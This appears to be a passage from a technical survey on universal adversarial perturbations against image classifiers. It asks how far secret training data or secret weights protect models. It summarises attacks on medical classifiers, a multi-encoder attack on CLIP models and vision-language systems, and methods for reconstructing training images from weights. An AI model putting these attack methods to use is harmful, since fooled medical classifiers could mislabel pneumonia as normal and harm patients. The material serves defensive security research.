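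How much secrecy protects depends on what else the attacker has.

| What the attacker has | Methods that still apply |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Every data-free method, and optimization on unrelated photographs |
| Some of the weights, or the public model the owner started from | The same methods, applied to the known part |
| No weights, but a public model for the same task | The same methods, with the public model as surrogate |
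| No weights and no similar model | Drawn patterns, patterns built on a model for another task, or repeated queries to the target |

### Public weights, secret data

Hiding the training set gives ImageNet classifiers with public weights little protection, because the best data-free methods and attacks built from COCO photographs both work almost as well as attacks built from the training photographs. But COCO photographs closely resemble those in ImageNet. Medical images look nothing like everyday photographs, so medical classifiers are a better test of whether hiding the training set helps.

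In medicine, too, a model's weights could realistically be public while its training data stays secret. As Minagi and colleagues point out, researchers have proposed that hospitals share trained models because they cannot share patient data.

Minagi and colleagues attacked classifiers for three tasks. The first task was to sort photographs of skin lesions into seven classes, including melanoma and ordinary moles. The second was to sort cross-sectional scans of the retina into four classes, and the third was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. For each task, they took Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them by continuing their training on between 1,800 and 7,840 medical images.

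They had the weights of the fine-tuned networks but used no medical images to build the perturbations. They ran a variant of the 2016 label-flipping method on 100,000 photographs from ImageNet or Open Images, another public collection. For comparison, they used perturbations that Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) had built from the medical training images in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*.

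For skin lesions and X-rays, the perturbation's l2 norm was limited to 4% of the average image's, so the root-mean-square change per pixel is at most about 10 on the 0–255 scale, though single pixels can change more. For retinal scans, the limit was 8% of the average image's largest pixel value, so no pixel changes by more than about 20. The table gives approximate fooling rates, in percent, for untargeted perturbations built from ordinary photographs.

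| Task | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 80 | 70 | 30–50 |
| Retinal scans | 40–60 | 60–70 | 60–70 |
| Chest X-rays | 50 | 50 | 50 |

These rates are far above those for random perturbations of the same size, but perturbations built from medical images did better. The gap was widest on chest X-rays, where the medical-image perturbation made Inception v3 misclassify nearly every test image.

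The 50% rate on X-rays understates the danger. The perturbation made the network label almost everything "normal". Half of the test images were normal to begin with, so their labels stayed the same, but the network also labeled most of the pneumonia cases normal.

For targeted perturbations, the next table gives the share of test images assigned to the chosen class. Each cell lists the results for medical images, ImageNet photographs, and a random perturbation, in that order.

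| Target class | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 97.9 / 98.8 / 64.1 | 99.2 / 96.2 / 70.2 | 98.7 / 86.6 / 73.3 |
| Melanoma | 97.1 / 97.1 / 14.5 | 97.7 / 96.0 / 11.8 | 97.6 / 10.5 / 8.8 |
| Normal retina | 98.2 / 98.2 / 27.6 | 99.4 / 99.7 / 29.3 | 98.6 / 92.3 / 26.5 |
| Abnormal retinal vessels | 99.3 / 99.2 / 26.5 | 99.7 / 35.5 / 26.1 | 99.9 / 98.3 / 25.4 |
| Normal chest | 99.3 / 97.6 / 55.7 | 99.3 / 100 / 54.4 | 99.6 / 95.7 / 54.8 |
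| Pneumonia | 97.8 / 60.0 / 45.0 | 99.1 / 75.3 / 46.1 | 99.8 / 72.3 / 44.1 |

Perturbations built from ordinary photographs produced the target label for more than 90% of images in 12 of the 18 cases. Results with Open Images were within five points of those with ImageNet in every case but one, so the attacker does not need the particular photographs used for pretraining.

Minagi and colleagues trace the weak pneumonia results to the X-ray networks labeling about 80% of ordinary photographs "pneumonia" before any attack. The algorithm skips photographs that already have the target label, so it rarely updates the perturbation. This doesn't explain the retinal results, where attacks aimed at the normal class succeeded even though it was the common label for photographs. The one clear failure there was for abnormal vessels on ResNet-50.

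A better loss might close some of these gaps, since the label-flipping method works less well than newer methods when the photographs come from another dataset. Minagi and colleagues did not try a cosine loss or a method that uses no photographs, so their figures probably underestimate what an attacker who has the weights can do.

### The part played by shared pretraining

Minagi and colleagues suspected that the attack works because fine-tuning changes a network only slightly, so a medical classifier that began as an ImageNet network would still respond to ordinary photographs much as that network did. To test this, they trained Inception v3 on each medical dataset from random weights and attacked it with perturbations twice as large as before. The table gives the fooling rates in percent.

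| Images used for the perturbation | Skin lesions | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training images | 92.7 | 74.5 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet photographs | 50.0 | 75.3 | 22.2 |
| None (random perturbation) | 7.3 | 9.9 | 0.4 |

The skin-lesion result supports their explanation. On the fine-tuned network, perturbations built from ordinary photographs had a fooling rate of about 80%. Since a fooling rate can't exceed 100%, this is at least about four-fifths of the rate for perturbations built from medical images. On the network without pretraining, ordinary photographs gave only slightly more than half the medical-image rate.

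On chest X-rays, perturbations built from ordinary photographs were about half as effective as those built from medical images, whether or not the network had been pretrained. Starting the network from random weights made it harder to fool with either kind. On retinal scans, perturbations built from photographs worked as well as those built from medical images, even though the network had never trained on a photograph. Pretraining on photographs therefore makes some attacks easier, but the attacks can work without it, at least when the attacker has the network's weights.

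### Partly known weights

The partial-access tests of IntriUAP showed that an attacker with only the first half of a network's layers can still build a strong perturbation in some cases. A more common situation is probably that an owner downloads a public model, fine-tunes it on private data and keeps the result secret, so the attacker knows the starting weights but not the final ones.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes an attacker who downloads a public encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other programs to use. The attacker builds a perturbation meant to work on any classifier that someone later fine-tunes from that encoder. Neither the attacker nor the defender knows the encoder's training data, so keeping it secret also limits the people trying to protect the classifier.

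The medical experiments don't show whether the attack works when the fine-tuned weights are secret, because Minagi and colleagues optimized the perturbation on those weights. They suggest that an attacker could estimate secret weights from the public model, but they did not test this. A direct test would build the perturbation on the public ImageNet network and apply it to the medical classifier.

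### Secret weights, but a public model for the same task

If the weights are secret too, the attacker has to rely on transfer. PSP-UAP has high transfer rates, but its surrogate and target models were all trained on ImageNet, so those rates don't measure how well an attack transfers when no outsider has trained a model on the owner's data.

CLIP models allow a somewhat better test, because several organizations have trained them on different collections of captioned images from the web. A CLIP model has one encoder for images and one for text. It classifies an image by comparing the image's embedding with the embeddings of captions such as "an image of a dog" and picking the closest caption.

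*X-Transfer Attacks* describes a universal perturbation built on up to 64 public CLIP encoders. The objective is to make the embedding of the perturbed image as different as possible from the embedding of the clean one. Computing this on every encoder at every step would be slow, so the method uses only a few at a time:

1. Draw a batch of photographs and add the current perturbation.
2. Give each encoder i the score Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ), and select the encoders with the highest scores.
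3. Measure the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed embeddings on the selected encoders, and take a step that lowers the average.
4. Clip the perturbation to the bound, which is 12 on the 0–255 scale.
5. Update Rᵢ, a running average of encoder i's similarity, for the selected encoders.

Here nᵢ is the number of times the method has selected encoder i, and n is the total number of selections. The first term favours encoders that the perturbation has not yet fooled, and the second favours encoders the method has rarely used.

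The researchers tested the result on nine encoders outside the surrogate pool. They report the relative loss of accuracy rather than the fooling rate, so a drop from 80% to 20% counts as a 75% loss. The table includes two data-free perturbations built on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The middle column averages eight image datasets, and all figures are percentages.

| Perturbation | Eight datasets | ImageNet only |
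|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP, from ResNet-152 | 40.7 | 24.3 |
| TRM-UAP, from GoogLeNet | 42.0 | 27.0 |
| X-Transfer, 1 CLIP encoder | 48.4 | 31.2 |
| X-Transfer, 16 encoders | 69.2 | 56.0 |
| X-Transfer, 32 encoders | 73.6 | 62.8 |
| X-Transfer, 64 encoders | 75.6 | 63.4 |

OpenAI trained five of the nine target encoders on a collection called WebImageText, which it did not release with the models. None of the 64 surrogates is listed as trained on that collection. Keeping both the weights and the dataset secret therefore did not protect these encoders. However, the surrogates may have trained on many of the same pictures, since collections gathered from the web can overlap.

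The attack also did not depend on a particular set of photographs. With 16 surrogates, optimizing on COCO instead of ImageNet lowered the average from 69.2% to 65.4%.

Having many public models matters more than choosing well among them. Selecting from the 16 encoders at random gave 66.9%, so the scoring rule accounts for only about two of the 21 points gained over a single encoder. An owner is much better protected when their task has one public model than when it has dozens.

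The data-free perturbations did worse, but their surrogates were ordinary classifiers. Results varied widely around the average. GD-UAP cut accuracy by 72.4% on CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, but by 18.7% on STL10, another set of everyday objects. Without figures for random noise, it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy loss on the small images comes from the perturbations' design.

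The perturbation built on 64 encoders also degraded four models that describe images or answer questions about them. The loss ranged from 4.0% for MiniGPT-4 to 67.3% for BLIP2, both on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs. These models contain CLIP-type image encoders that were not in the surrogate pool.

Two studies found weaker transfer. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), perturbations built for matching images with text lost much of their effect on models for captioning or for locating objects. The researchers expected this, given the differences in data, architecture and task. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested a different kind of attack, a visible patch for infrared images, on four CLIP-type encoders. Patches built on OpenAI's encoder succeeded at least 94% of the time on that encoder,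 but averaged between 31% and 51% over the target encoders. Patches built on MetaCLIP, which was trained on a different dataset, averaged between 13% and 28%. The researchers suggest that differences in pretraining data are part of the reason, along with model size and how each encoder adapts to infrared images.

### Secret weights and no similar model

Secrecy should help most against an attacker with no weights, no data and no comparable model, but this is also the case with the least evidence. Such an attacker can still use procedural noise, but the tests of that noise covered networks for ordinary photographs.

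The attacker could also build a perturbation on a public model for a different task. The closest evidence favours the defender. Perturbations built on the chest X-ray network worked poorly against ImageNet classifiers, even though that network had started from ImageNet weights.

A third option is to send images to the target classifier and adjust the perturbation based on its outputs. *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (2021) applies this approach to classifiers for skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The attack works without the model's weights but requires a set of input images and repeated access to the classifier. Minagi and colleagues suggest that ordinary photographs could replace medical images here too, though they did not test this.

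Their randomly initialized networks would be good targets for a proper test. A researcher could build PSP-UAP patterns on public ImageNet networks and apply them to these targets without using the targets' weights. Comparing the success rates with those on the fine-tuned versions would show how much protection an unusual training set gives when the attacker has no related model.

### What the weights reveal about the training data

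Publishing weights also gives away some information about the hidden images, which is how DeepInversion can synthesize realistic substitutes from batch normalization statistics.

Yin and colleagues tested how well such images can replace the originals for shrinking a network. They removed 20% of ResNet-50's filters and retrained it to imitate the full network. Its accuracy reached 73.3% with synthesized images, 73.8% with COCO photographs and 74.9% with 100,000 ImageNet photographs. When they removed half of the filters, the figures were 60.7%, 66.0% and 69.8%. Images synthesized from the weights are thus a usable substitute for the training set, although unrelated photographs worked better.

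A universal perturbation can reveal what kind of images a model was trained on. *X-Transfer Attacks* built one on CLIP encoders fine-tuned on satellite pictures, and it looked like satellite imagery even when optimized on ImageNet photographs.

Neither result recovers an individual training picture. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, did recover some, from small networks that separate two classes. Their method relies on a theorem about networks trained for a very long time, whose weights θ approach a solution of

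θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here Φ is the network's output, xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1) and λᵢ is a nonnegative coefficient. The gradient ∇_θ Φ measures how the output changes when each of the network's weights changes slightly. Only the images closest to the decision boundary have a λᵢ above zero, so only those can be recovered.

The attacker knows the weights θ but not the training images. The method starts with random images and values of λᵢ, then adjusts both until the right-hand side matches θ. Haim and colleagues used this method to recover recognizable copies of training images from a network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles.

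Small training sets are more exposed because they have fewer unknowns to solve for. That network has about 4 million weights, and each gives one equation, while 500 images of 3,072 values each have about 1.5 million unknowns. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, but the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs contain nearly 200 billion values at its input size. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Reconstruction* that recovery is impossible in general when the unknowns outnumber the equations. An attacker might still recover a few images, or use knowledge of what photographs look like to make up for the missing equations.

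Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique answer either. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives a simple example. A straight line fitted to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) is the same as one fitted to (1, 1) and (2, 2), so it is impossible to tell from the line which pair was used. Shen and colleagues studied two-layer networks in which each unit raises its input to a fixed power. With a power of 1, the equations determine only a weighted sum of the images, but with a power of 3 or more and enough units, they determine the individual images near the boundary.

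Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved a limit on the attack for ReLU networks. If an attacker replaces one recovered image with two others on opposite sides of it, and all three switch on the same units, the equation still holds. When the training images do not span the whole space of inputs, infinitely many false training sets fit the weights, some arbitrarily far from the true one. An attacker who knows the range of valid pixel values can rule out many of these. In their experiments on synthetic data and CIFAR images, reconstruction worsened as the attacker's prior knowledge weakened.

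Other recent methods assume that the attacker also knows some of the weights from before training. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) reports using the trained weights and the last layer's starting weights to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images that look identical to the originals. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves that training data can be approximately recovered from sufficiently wide two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. Fine-tuning a public model reveals most of the starting weights, but usually not those of the new last layer.

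These guarantees cover much simpler networks than the classifiers used to test universal perturbations. An attacker who only wants a universal perturbation doesn't need to reconstruct anything.

### Other reasons for secrecy, and the question of cost

Owners also withhold training sets for reasons unrelated to perturbations. Nayak and colleagues list dataset size, ownership and privacy, and mention a Facebook face-recognition model trained on 4 million confidential pictures. A perturbation that fools such a model without using its training pictures does not expose anyone's face, weaken a licence that forbids redistribution, or reduce the value of a dataset that competitors lack. The reconstruction results do concern privacy directly, and are a reason to be careful with weights, especially when a small network has learned from a few hundred sensitive images.

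When the weights are public, hiding the training data does not increase the computation an attack needs, since Fast Feature Fool was far quicker than the 2016 method. A defender therefore can't justify secrecy on those grounds. Without the data, though, the attack may be weaker, as it was on the chest X-rays.

An attacker needs more computation if the weights are hidden too. With 16 surrogate encoders, X-Transfer took between 0.3 and 8 GPU-days, depending on how many encoders it used at each step. But only the first attacker has to do this computation, because the researchers published their perturbations in a public collection, and anyone can apply one with three lines of code.

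Adversarial training protected CLIP encoders against these perturbations much better than hiding the training set did. On two encoders trained to resist pixel changes of up to 2 on the 0–255 scale, X-Transfer reduced accuracy by only 13.4% and 6.6%. The protection was narrow, however, because a visible patch reduced accuracy by about 96% on both.

On these figures, hiding the training set should help most when an owner trains from random weights on unusual images and also keeps the weights private. In the medical tests, however, training from random weights took six times as many passes through the data and lowered accuracy on skin lesions from 87.7% to 79.2%, though accuracy on the other two tasks barely changed.
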